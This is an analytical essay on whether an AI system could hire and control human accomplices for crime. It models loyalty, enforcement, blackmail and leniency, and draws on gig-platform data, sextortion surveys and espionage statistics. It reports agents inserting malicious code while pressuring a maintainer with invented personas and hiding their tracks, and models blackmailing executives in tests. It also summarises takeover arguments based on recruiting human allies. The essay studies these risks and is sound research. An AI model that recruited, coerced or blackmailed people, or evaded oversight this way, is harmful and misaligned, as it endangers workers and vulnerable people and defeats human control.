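An AI system that hired people for crimes would be more remote than any boss in prison or in hiding, because it could never turn up in person and would have no old friends to send. Part of what it would need already exists. RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026, lets AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) post paid jobs for people. In December 2026, the site advertised more than 787,000 profiles listing over 100 countries, and said it held payment in escrow until the requester approved proof of the work.

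The number of profiles on RentAHuman is a poor guide to how much work gets done. Landes (2026), in *Rent-a-Human*, reported early on that the site claimed more than 70,000 people when researchers could find only 83 visible profiles, and that a $40 job to collect a parcel had drawn 30 applicants but had not been done. In Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), the reporter earned nothing. Humans as well as AI agents post jobs there, and heise online's *Rent a human* suggests that some of the sillier requests may exist to feed the hype.

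Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, downloaded the 303 jobs publicly listed on 20 February 2026. The median pay was $25 per worker, and 99 of the jobs had come through channels built for software. They sorted 35 jobs into six kinds of abuse, such as opening accounts in bulk and impersonating someone in job interviews, though they counted 51 abusive jobs when testing screening rules. They couldn't rule out that people were behind the posts that looked automated. They also applied some labels loosely, classing a request to bring a cold drink to a man at a door in Barcelona as security-relevant. Krook (2026) quotes that post in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, and it reads like an AI agent ordering a Pepsi for its user.

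In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute found that an agent working on a hacking exercise had tried to slip malicious code into a real software project (*Incident Report*, 2026). The agent invented several people to press one of the project's maintainers to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. Agents took unsanctioned action in 10 of the 122 test runs. The institute had deliberately given them internet access and switched off some safeguards, and it could not tell how far the agent that submitted the malicious code believed it was in a fictional test. In the simulations in *Claude Coke* (Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues, 2026), agents running small businesses often went bankrupt, and the pressure to recover losses often led them to harmful choices.

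Neither of these cases involved hiring anyone. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed case of an AI system hiring people for a crime on its own initiative. This is only weak evidence that it has never happened, because someone who did such a job might not have known it was criminal or that an AI was paying.

### The tools one by one

| Tool | Would a remote AI have it? | Main difficulty |
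|---|---|---|
| Kinship | No | It could hire two brothers, but they would be loyal to each other |
| Common background | No | It can write in a dialect, but has no neighbors who know the recruit |
| Mutual guilt | Half of it | It can hold a worker's secrets but has little to offer in return |
| Pay | Yes, while it controls money | Companies can freeze its accounts |
| Debt | It can lend | It must hire someone to collect |
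| Violence | It must hire it | The enforcer may cheat too |
| Reputation | Weakly | Names and accounts are easy to replace |
| Escrow | It must use someone else's | Escrow covers the worker's fee, not the goods the worker carries |
| Monitoring | Yes, for messages and files | Elsewhere it needs cameras or hired observers |

Mutual guilt fails because an AI system has less to lose from exposure than a person does. A smuggler who gives a pilot proof of his own tax evasion risks prison if he cheats the pilot. An AI system can't go to prison, so its confession would guarantee little. A worker might be able to get it shut down or cut off from its money, but that threat is weak against a system that can start again elsewhere.

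The same weakness affects every promise an AI makes. Schelling argued that people lend to companies because they can take them to court. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) points out that no legal system recognizes an AI as a person, so a worker can't sue one for unpaid wages. Lawful experiments solve this by having a human-run company employ the workers. Fortune (2026) reports that Luna, an AI agent that manages a San Francisco shop for the research company Andon Labs, hired two full-time workers, with Andon Labs as their formal employer guaranteeing their pay. A criminal AI would need a front person for this role, who could take the assets, as Anders Jahre's nominee did.

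Pay is the AI's best tool, but it depends on other people's systems. Krook notes that an agent can hire people through ordinary freelance sites only if a user supplies a credit card or login. The user can cancel the card, the bank can block the payment, and the site can close the account. Cryptocurrency is harder to freeze, but the AI would still be running on computers that somebody else controls.

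### Who would make the enforcer honest?

Suppose a courier steals $100,000 from an AI, which pays an enforcer $20,000 to get it back. The enforcer can keep the fee and claim that the courier has vanished. He can also recover the money and keep it, or agree with the courier to split it. The AI could hire a second enforcer to watch the first, but then it would need a reason to trust the second.

If the courier thinks an enforcer is only 60% likely to do the job, the 50% chance of punishment in the loyalty condition falls to 30%. The left side then drops from $104,000 to $84,000, so the courier does better by stealing.

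Human bosses have the same problem, but they don't have to rely only on hired strangers. A boss can go himself or send his brother, and the Mexican Mafia can wait for a debtor to arrive in jail. An AI has only strangers to send. The customers of Besa Mafia, who ordered murders from a website and got none, were in a similar position. An AI could ask its workers to watch each other, but they could then conspire because they would know how to find each other.

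A remote AI principal might try to pass itself off as a gang, since a courier who has only seen messages can't tell whether a gang is behind them. Suppose couriers think they are equally likely to be working for a gang that punishes 80% of thefts or a lone AI system that punishes none. They would then expect 40% of thefts to be punished. After they learn of one unpunished theft, their estimate of the chance that they work for a gang falls from 50% to 17%, and the share of thefts they expect to be punished falls to 13%. Keeping couriers apart would stop this news from spreading, but it would also stop them from hearing about any real punishment.

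### Proving that it is the same AI

A reputation is valuable only if it stays with the party that earned it. Mehta and Deshkumar found one account that had posted 20 jobs under three names. A worker cheated under one name would have had trouble warning people about the other two. Of the 37 jobs marked as completed, 35 had no recorded worker, which suggests that requesters could close a job without paying anyone. One of the researchers tested this by applying for a job that offered a small fee for following an Instagram page. The researcher followed the page and sent proof, but nobody accepted the application or paid.

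An honest AI would have trouble proving that it is the same system an intermediary dealt with before. It could use an encryption key to show that it controls the account that paid last month, as drug sellers did when they moved from Evolution to Agora, but the key would not show that the same system was using it. The developer might have replaced the model with a version that behaves differently, or a person might have taken the key. Many copies of the AI might also share one key, in which case a promise made by one copy would be reliable only if all the others kept it.

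Punishment has the same problem. Krook asks what it would mean to punish an AI agent. A ban on one copy does little if the user can open a new account, and a ban on the whole model also affects every copy that did nothing wrong. Help Net Security's *The AI criminal mastermind is already hiring on gig platforms* adds that an agent can reappear under a new account faster than the authorities can act. This makes an AI harder to stop, but it also gives workers less reason to trust its promises, because it can easily abandon a bad reputation.

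In the AISI tests, when someone publicly challenged an agent's code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. But one agent left public messages explaining how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and used them. The accounts carried over from one agent to the next, but GitHub, which hosted the project, could close them.

### Attention, numbers and ignorance

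An AI also has advantages that human principals lack. It can answer messages at any hour, so it can reply to a worker's excuse immediately and notice every missed deadline. Tom Ryan of RetailWire reports that Luna monitors the staff at the San Francisco shop through security cameras.

Constant attention can be unpleasant, however. Wilkins, in *Man Lets AI Rent His Body*, quotes a worker who had been micromanaged before but found an AI employer's "incessant messages" worse. A worker who resents the job has one more reason to leave or report it. An attentive manager can also judge badly. After one of the shop's employees was late for 17 of 23 shifts, Luna first suggested a formal warning and recommended dismissal only after further guidance, according to MENA Startup Digest's *Andon Labs AI Agent Recommends First Employee Firing at San Francisco Store*. An AI-generated summary in OECD's *AI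 Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026) reports that Luna also tried to hire someone in Afghanistan by mistake.

An AI would also have an advantage in scale, since it could write to thousands of people at once, while a human boss may struggle to manage 20 couriers. But more workers mean more people who might go to the police. If each worker has a 1% chance of doing so in a given month, the chance of at least one report that month is about 10% with 10 workers, 63% with 100, and almost 100% with 1,000.

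Dividing the work so that each person knows very little would limit the damage if one of them informed. But jobs from the same employer can still be linked. Using only public data, Mehta and Deshkumar were able to connect jobs posted under different names through account numbers, timing and repeated wording. A platform also has the private messages and payment records.

The most unusual advantage is that workers may not know what they are doing or for whom. The website labelled the poster as human for 300 of the 303 jobs, including all 99 that came through software channels. According to AI Directory, Luna didn't tell job applicants that it was an AI.

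An unwitting worker costs less than one who knows the job is criminal. The courier who wanted an extra $3,000 a month for the risk of prison would not ask for it if he thought he was carrying brochures, and he would have no reason to steal them. But he might leave the parcel on a train or open it for a customs officer. Many crimes need at least one participant who understands enough to keep quiet, and that person will want extra pay for the risk.

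### The base case without fear

Without violence or a hostage, the intermediary in the base case has only one reason to stay loyal, the future value of the job, which is $9,000 at a premium of $1,000 a month. To deter a theft of $100,000, the AI would have to raise the premium to about $11,111 a month. Or it could keep the premium at $1,000 and let the intermediary hold no more than $9,000 at a time.

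Splitting the load among more couriers doesn't reduce the total premium. Twelve couriers carrying $8,333 each would need a premium of $926 each, which still totals $11,111. One courier who made twelve trips in a month, delivering each load before collecting the next, would need only one $926 premium. But if a trip costs $8,000 in fees and tickets, the eleven extra trips would add $88,000. Splitting digital work into small steps is far cheaper because sending another file costs almost nothing.

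The required premium rises further if the worker doubts that the AI will last. Suppose he sees an additional 10% chance each month that someone will freeze the AI's accounts. The weight he puts on next month then falls from 0.9 to 0.81, and the premium needed to protect $100,000 rises to about $23,500. At a premium of $1,000, the AI could safely trust him with only about $4,300.

A courier may also doubt that the AI will pay. In the first example, a courier who would take the job for $5,000 a month needs $16,111 to stay honest. If he expects to be paid only 80% of the time, the AI has to promise about $20,100.

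These sums apply only to people who handle something valuable. A person paid $25 to photograph a building has nothing to steal, so the AI doesn't need to pay a premium to prevent theft. The only risk is what the person might tell someone else.

### How widely could an AI recruit?

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022), Holden Karnofsky argued that AI systems without bodies could still overpower humanity, partly by recruiting human allies. He suggested that they could manipulate people, threaten them, or sincerely promise to treat them well once the AIs were in charge. The allies would rent servers and buy property, which would officially belong to humans and so attract less suspicion. Krook expects AI agents to act as criminal masterminds "soon", by hiring people through freelance sites.

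The evidence on hired criminals supports the recruiting part of this argument much better than the loyalty part. By RentAHuman's own count, hundreds of thousands of people have signed up to work for AI agents, and Swedish teenagers agree to carry out shootings for people they know only by username. But Karnofsky's allies would have to hold valuable property for a long time, and strangers do that job worst. If an ally could sell $10 million of property and keep the money, the premium needed to deter theft would be about $1.1 million a month in the base case. Even if the ally were patient enough and the job secure enough for δ to be 0.99, the premium would be about $101,000 a month.

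Karnofsky can answer this because he assumes the AIs are rich. On the estimates he used, the computing power that trained the first human-level system could also run several hundred million copies of it for a year. If those copies earned as much as skilled people, they could afford the premiums and replace whatever their allies stole. The loyalty condition is therefore a serious obstacle for a single agent with a modest budget, but a much smaller one for the population Karnofsky describes.

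The promise of good treatment later is less persuasive. Suppose an ally gives the AIs a 1% chance of winning and a 50% chance of keeping their word once they have won and no longer need the ally's help. The ally should then value a $10 million reward at $50,000, before any discount for the wait.

Affection might keep an intermediary loyal where money doesn't. In December 2021, police arrested Jaswant Singh Chail in the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow. He had told a chatbot companion that he meant to kill the Queen, and it had replied, "That's very wise." The judge accepted that the encouragement had influenced him, though Help Net Security notes that his intention came first. His case shows that a chatbot can strengthen a vulnerable person's resolve. But he was not an employee who could steal from his employer or consider a prosecutor's deal, so the case gives little idea of how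 long such loyalty would last.

### Would leniency work better against an AI?

An arrested courier who expects retaliation as bad as 4 years in prison will testify only if it shortens his sentence by more than 4 years. If he knew that his employer was an AI with nobody to send after him, a reduction of a few months could be enough. The police might persuade him to testify just by proving to him that no gang was behind the messages.

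To earn leniency, the courier would also need to offer useful evidence. The US federal sentencing guideline allows a lower sentence for help in investigating or prosecuting "another person", which an AI is not. If a human user gave the orders, the courier's evidence could be valuable. If the AI acted alone, it is unclear whether helping the police to shut it down would qualify, although a prosecutor could still drop or reduce the charges.

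Leniency for couriers who testify could also backfire by making them cheaper for an AI to hire. In the Italian model of accomplice witnesses, leniency lowers the courier's pay but leaves the boss worse off overall because it exposes him to prison. An AI would also pay the courier less, but it could not be imprisoned. Suppose again that the courier has a 20% chance of being investigated and values a year of freedom at $50,000. If he has no retaliation to fear, a deal that reduces his sentence from 10 years to 4 cuts his expected sentence from 2 years to 0.8, so he would accept $60,000 less. If his testimony raised the AI's chance of losing its operation by 10 percentage points, the deal would deter the AI only if the operation was worth more than $600,000 to it.

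So leniency would probably be unusually good at getting people to inform, but less good at stopping the principal. It would work best if the courier's evidence led investigators to something the AI couldn't easily replace, such as its money, its computers or the person who set it running.

### What an unwitting worker could tell the police

A worker who didn't know about the crime may not need leniency. Krook illustrates the English doctrine of the innocent agent with an old case. A man named Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple, and she ate some and gave the rest to their child, who died. The law treated Saunders as the murderer and his wife as innocent because she didn't know about the poison. A person who photographs a building for an AI could be innocent in the same way, though deliberately avoiding questions might count as knowing about the crime.

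Such a worker can describe the job, hand over the messages, and say when and where things happened and how the money arrived. This doesn't reveal what the job was for or who did the other parts, but it gives the police an account name and a date, which they can use to ask the platform for the rest.

Krook suggests that the messages could also show who was responsible. If the AI told the worker that its user had asked for one thing but it had decided to do another, the message would be evidence that the user was not responsible. But the AI could have made up the user, just as it could make up a software engineer, so the police would have to compare the message with the AI's own records.

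Most strange jobs are harmless, which makes reports hard to use. If 100 of 100,000 jobs belonged to a crime, and workers reported 80% of those and 2% of the others, the police would receive 80 useful reports and 1,998 false alarms. Screening by the platform might help. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven simple rules that flagged 52 jobs with one false alarm, but they tested the rules on the same 303 jobs they had read before writing them. Criminals could also learn to word their requests differently.

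The law could also discourage reporting. Krook assessed whether each person or system involved in a set of scenarios would be liable, and found no liability in nine of 20 cases. Five of those nine are the AI itself, counted once in each scenario. He proposes strict liability, which means guilt without intent, for users and workers who take risks that are common knowledge. This would make people more careful about accepting odd jobs. But a worker who discovered the truth afterwards would already be guilty, which would give the AI leverage it had lacked. Exempting workers who report promptly would remove that leverage.

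## Could surveillance and blackmail replace violence?

Surveillance and blackmail seem like natural replacements for violence because an AI can do both without a body. It can read a worker's messages at any hour, and if it knows about the worker's guilt, it can threaten exposure. Surveillance makes the principal more likely to notice a betrayal, but doesn't punish anyone by itself. Blackmail threatens a punishment that other people would carry out, such as the police, an employer or a spouse.

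### What does watching add?

In the base case without violence or a hostage, a thief risks only the job, worth $9,000. If the AI has an even chance of noticing a theft, the expected loss is $4,500. Perfect surveillance would double that to $9,000, still far too little to deter the theft of a $100,000 load. The AI would also notice a missing load without surveillance, when it failed to arrive.

Surveillance works better against skimming. A worker who would lose a job worth $9,000 if caught loses money on average by skimming $500 once the chance of detection passes about 6%. An AI could also stop some betrayals partway, for example by cutting off a worker's access to its files, but it can't do the same with physical goods the worker is carrying.

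Surveillance becomes much more valuable when the AI can also punish. Suppose the worker has a secret whose exposure would be as bad for him as losing $50,000. He thinks there is an 80% chance that the AI would expose him if it noticed a betrayal, and a 10% chance that the secret would get out even if he stayed loyal. The secret then adds 70% × $50,000 = $35,000 to his expected loss from a theft that the AI notices. In total, a thief expects to lose $22,000 if the AI has an even chance of noticing, and $44,000 if it is certain to notice.

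Real surveillance makes mistakes. If 10 of 1,000 workers are disloyal, and a monitoring system flags 90% of them and 5% of the loyal ones, it flags 9 disloyal workers and about 50 loyal workers. An AI that exposed the secrets of everyone flagged would anger those 50 loyal workers, who would no longer have a secret to protect and could describe their employer to the police.

### Why should the victim believe the threat?

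The legal economist Steven Shavell uses "blackmail" for a threat to expose information unless the victim gives up money or something else of value, and "extortion" for a threat of future injury to a person or their property. When nobody can enforce promises, neither a blackmailer nor an extortionist can commit to carrying out the threat if the victim refuses, or to leaving the victim alone after payment. *Threats Without Binding Commitment* (Shavell and Spier, 2002) models this situation. In the model, the victim can safely refuse if carrying out the threat would leave the threatener worse off. If it would leave the threatener better off, the threat's success depends on whether the threatener can repeat it after a payment.

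An AI can expose an accomplice just by sending a message, but reporting him to the police also gives them a witness. Suppose the AI's operation is worth $200,000, and there is a 30% chance that an arrested courier would lead investigators to its accounts. Exposing him would then cost the AI $60,000 on average and recover none of the stolen money. A courier who works this out will put the chance of exposure well below 80%. If he puts it at 20%, the secret adds only $5,000 to the expected cost of betrayal.

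The Alignment Forum post *Extortion and trade negotiations* defines extortion as involving a threat that the extorter would rather not carry out, even after the victim resists. Such a threat is credible only if something beyond the single encounter backs it, such as the extorter's temper or reputation. Gang bosses build a reputation through punishments that others hear about. A blackmailer will find this harder, because victims hide what happened to them. Other workers might hear that a colleague's old fraud had been exposed without learning that an AI exposed it, or why.

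Once the AI carries out its threat and the secret is public, it also has nothing left to threaten this worker with, so it has a reason to keep the secret and go on making demands. The worker can foresee this. If he refuses a demand, he expects to lose 80% × $50,000 = $40,000. If he gives in to a single demand for unpaid work that he values at $5,000, he still runs the 10% risk of a leak, so his total expected loss is $10,000 and he does better to give in. But if he expects the same demand every month, the work alone costs him $50,000 at δ = 0.9, and he does better to refuse. A blackmailer would therefore be more successful if he could credibly promise to ask only once.

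Leniency gives him another way to escape the blackmail. Suppose a prosecutor's offer would cut the cost of confessing to $15,000. Meeting two monthly demands and risking a leak would cost him $14,500, but meeting three would bring the total to $18,550. So he would confess as soon as he expected a third demand, and nobody could use the secret against him again.

A principal also can't use the same secret both to underpay a worker and to keep him from stealing. With a hold worth $35,000, the AI could cut the worker's pay to about $3,900 a month below what he could earn elsewhere before he would prefer to leave. At that point staying is as bad for him as exposure, so he has no reason not to steal whatever he can reach. The hold protects the AI's property only if the AI doesn't also use it to push down his pay, and the worker has to believe that it won't.

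Hübert and Little (2021) modeled political leaders who use compromising information to make subordinates report honestly. In their model, this can leave both sides better off. But the information may leak by accident, and an organization known for using it may damage everyone's reputation. A subordinate who would otherwise have told the truth may then say nothing, which would be a serious problem for an AI that relied on its couriers to tell it what had happened at the airport.

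### How young people respond to threats from strangers

Despite these problems, people do coerce others from a distance, and the harm can be severe. Most of the evidence comes from sextortion, threats to share sexual images of the victim. *Sexual Extortion & Young People* (2025), from the child-safety nonprofit Thorn, surveyed 1,200 people aged 13 to 20. Of these, 285 had experienced sextortion as minors, and 61% of those victims knew the offender only online.

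Many victims gave the offender something. Eighteen percent sent more sexual images, 10% sent images of someone else, and 10% met the offender for sexual activity. Nine percent received a demand to hurt themselves, 15% harmed themselves after the extortion, and one in seven told nobody about it.

Some groups make this kind of control their main purpose. In March 2025 the FBI warned of violent online networks that use threats and blackmail to make children, typically aged 10 to 17, harm themselves or produce sexual images. Britain's National Crime Agency said the same month that reports of such networks had risen sixfold between 2022 and 2024. The Swedish 18-year-old who arranged attempted murders over the internet was active in such networks. So an offender can sometimes obtain extreme obedience without meeting or paying the victim.

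Children are especially vulnerable to sexual extortion. The Australian Institute of Criminology's *Impacts of sexual extortion on minors* (2025) links this partly to their time online, greater tolerance of risk and immaturity. It adds that embarrassment and fear of the offender keep many victims from reporting. Blackmail by an AI could therefore do serious harm to isolated young people, even if it were a poor way to run a smuggling business.

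The same surveys also show limits to coercion. In Thorn's sample, 43% of victims reported doing none of the things on a list of responses that included sending more images and meeting the offender. Victims who knew the offender in person were 12 percentage points less likely to report this than those who knew the offender only online, and far more likely to know that the offender had carried out a threat (33%, compared with 8%). Someone nearby can learn more about a victim and reach the victim's friends, so distance seems to weaken coercion, although the two groups of offenders also wanted different things.

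Thorn's *Trends in Financial Sextortion* (2024) analyzed reports to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. In 1,837 reports, the victim or the company making the report named a site where the offender had threatened to publish images. Only 102 of those reports, about 6%, confirmed that the offender had carried out the threat. We would expect a low rate if blackmailers lose their leverage once they publish the images. But the true rate may be higher, because people often file a report before they know how the case will end, and victims don't see every message an offender sends.

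Payment doesn't reliably end the demands. Among the reports that described effects on the victim, 38% mentioned paying, and 27% of those described further demands. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection found from more than 6,500 accounts on a support forum that giving in generally led to frequent new demands. *Sextortion*, a review of research, also found that compliance often led to escalation.

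The sources probably disagree because they count different people. The Australian Institute of Criminology's *Sexual extortion of Australian adolescents* (2025) notes that boys make up 90% to 100% of cases in studies of tip lines, while girls make up 77% to 91% of victims in surveys. Even a collection as large as the 23,000 anonymous reports that Edwards and Hollely (2023) analyzed in *Online sextortion* covers only people who looked for help. Victims who paid once and heard nothing more have less reason to write in, and those who are still obeying in silence won't appear.

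Generative AI is making the crime easier to commit. *Traces of Abuse* (2026) points out that offenders no longer need a real intimate image, and that less contact with the victim leaves investigators fewer clues. About one in eight victims in Thorn's survey had faced a threat involving a fake image. But an invented scandal would give a blackmailer less power over a courier, because police and employers can check whether an alleged crime took place.

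A courier has committed a crime, so he has more to fear from the police than a blackmailed teenager does. But a smuggler needs the same couriers to handle valuable goods reliably for months, and would have no business if most of them refused. An extortionist can profit even if most victims refuse, and loses little when one blocks him.

### How often does coercion produce spies?

Intelligence services have far more experience keeping people obedient for years, and more resources for watching them. In *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans*, a report for the US defense research center PERSEREC, Herbig (2017) coded the motives of 209 Americans who committed espionage-related offenses. The table shows how many people had each motive as their only or main one.

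| Sole or main motive | Began 1947–1979 (68 people) | Began 1980–1989 (74) | Began 1990–2015 (67) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 30 | 47 | 25 |
| Loyalty to another country or cause | 15 | 13 | 24 |
| Grievance, usually about work | 12 | 5 | 10 |
| Pleasing a partner, friend or handler | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Coercion | 5 | 0 | 0 |

Coercion was the main motive for 2% of the spies, and money for 49%. Coercion played some part in 11 cases, but only two of those people began spying in the 1980s and two after 1990. Herbig explains that the two most common forms of pressure largely disappeared. After the Iron Curtain fell, communist governments could no longer threaten relatives trapped in Eastern Europe. As Americans became more accepting of homosexuality, threats to expose someone as gay became much less effective.

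These figures need some adjustment because about 60% of the most recent group volunteered, so nobody had to coerce them into starting. If both recent coercion cases were among the roughly 27 recruits, the share of recruits who were coerced would be 7%. Vetting may also keep people with obvious secrets out of sensitive jobs. The data cover only people whose spying became known, so they leave out anyone who reported a threat, which would count as a failure of coercion, and anyone who obeyed and escaped notice.

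Herbig took the motives from public sources, in which spies tend to excuse themselves. Coercion is a good excuse, so its rarity among these motives is more striking.

Handlers seem to rely more on a warm relationship than on threats. Wanting to please someone was at least a minor motive for 6 people in the earliest group and 22 in the latest. Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for Moscow, wrote to his handlers in 2000 that he had come close to sacrificing himself for them, and complained, "I get silence". An AI could answer such a letter within seconds. If intermediaries are like spies, patient attention would keep them loyal better than threats would.

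### What AI models did in tests

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested whether AI models would try blackmail. Each model could read and send email at a fictional company. In one version of the test, the model's goal was to serve American interests. The emails showed that an executive named Kyle was about to shut the model down and was having an affair.

Fortune (2025) reported that Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Some models acknowledged what they were doing. One wrote that using the affair "could be considered blackmail", called this an ethical gray area, and put its goal first.

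Critics objected that the scenario was contrived because it put the threat and the perfect secret for blackmail in the same inbox and gave the model little to work with except email. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) partly support this objection in *Teaching Claude Why*. They think Claude took the prompt for the start of a dramatic story and fell back on how AIs behave in fiction. In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. The Next Web (2026) replied that the harm is the same whether or not the model is playing a role. That is true if the model has a real email account, but the objection still matters for estimating how often blackmail would happen in ordinary work.

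Newer Claude models do much better. Kutasov and colleagues tried several kinds of training on Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved 22% of the time on average across tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. Training it on examples of an AI behaving well in similar situations only reduced the rate to 15%. When the examples also included reasoning about ethics, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the AI advised people on their own ethical dilemmas, worked just as well.

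Claude Opus 4.5 scored zero on the tests, and The Next Web reports the same for every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025. The zeros are less reassuring for Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 because Anthropic had trained them on situations much like the test. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports that Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate rose from zero to about 7% when researchers suppressed internal signs that it recognized a test.

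Lynch and colleagues also searched for other kinds of misconduct in 14 models from six developers. In one simulated run, Gemini 3.1 Pro found a confidential personnel file to help a user blackmail a fellow board member. Because the researchers were looking for failures, such examples show that this behavior is possible but can't be used to estimate how often it happens.

Outside the laboratory, an AI agent using the name MJ Rathbun published a personal attack on a volunteer who had rejected its code, to make him change his mind. By publishing the attack rather than threatening to, it gave up most of the leverage a threat might have had.

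### From one threat to months of obedience

The blackmail tests measured whether a model would make a threat. The executive, Kyle, was fictional, so the tests did not show whether a real executive would have given in, told a colleague or switched the system off. A threat from an AI also gives people a strong reason to shut the AI down.

The simulation that comes closest to managing a reluctant person involved no blackmail. Lynch and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 play an assistant at an AI company that was about to publish a misleading safety result. When the company blocked the assistant's attempts to tell outsiders, the assistant gave an anxious employee named Jenny evidence and encouragement, and helped her word a public question, which she posted. But another AI played Jenny, who already shared some of the assistant's concern.

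Keeping a human obedient for months would be much harder. If a blackmailed worker has a 2% chance each week of confiding in someone who goes to the police, the chance of this happening within six months is about 41%. The AI would also have to keep its accounts and its knowledge of the secret throughout, and respond convincingly each time the worker tested it. No published experiment has measured whether a model can do this to a real person, and one would be hard to run ethically.

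### Which betrayals would blackmail deter?

Blackmail might deter a worker with a damaging secret and a decent wage from stealing moderately valuable loads. In the example with perfect surveillance, it would protect loads worth up to $44,000 if the worker believed the threat. Like shared guilt, it works poorly against skimming, for which dismissal is a more believable penalty. It would also do little to stop a worker from selling information in a conversation the AI couldn't observe.

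Blackmail is more likely to provoke informing than any other betrayal. A worker who earns $1,000 a month more than he could elsewhere gives up $9,000 by going to the police. If the AI uses his secret to push his pay $1,000 a month below what he could earn elsewhere, he gains $9,000 by getting away. Fear of exposure would normally stop him, but immunity for the old crime removes that fear. A prosecutor may also be more sympathetic to a courier who acted under threat than to one who acted for money.

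Immunity doesn't remove the threat to reveal an affair, but the worker can end that blackmail by telling his spouse first. Telling her may be painful, but he only has to do it once, while the demands could continue for as long as he keeps the secret.
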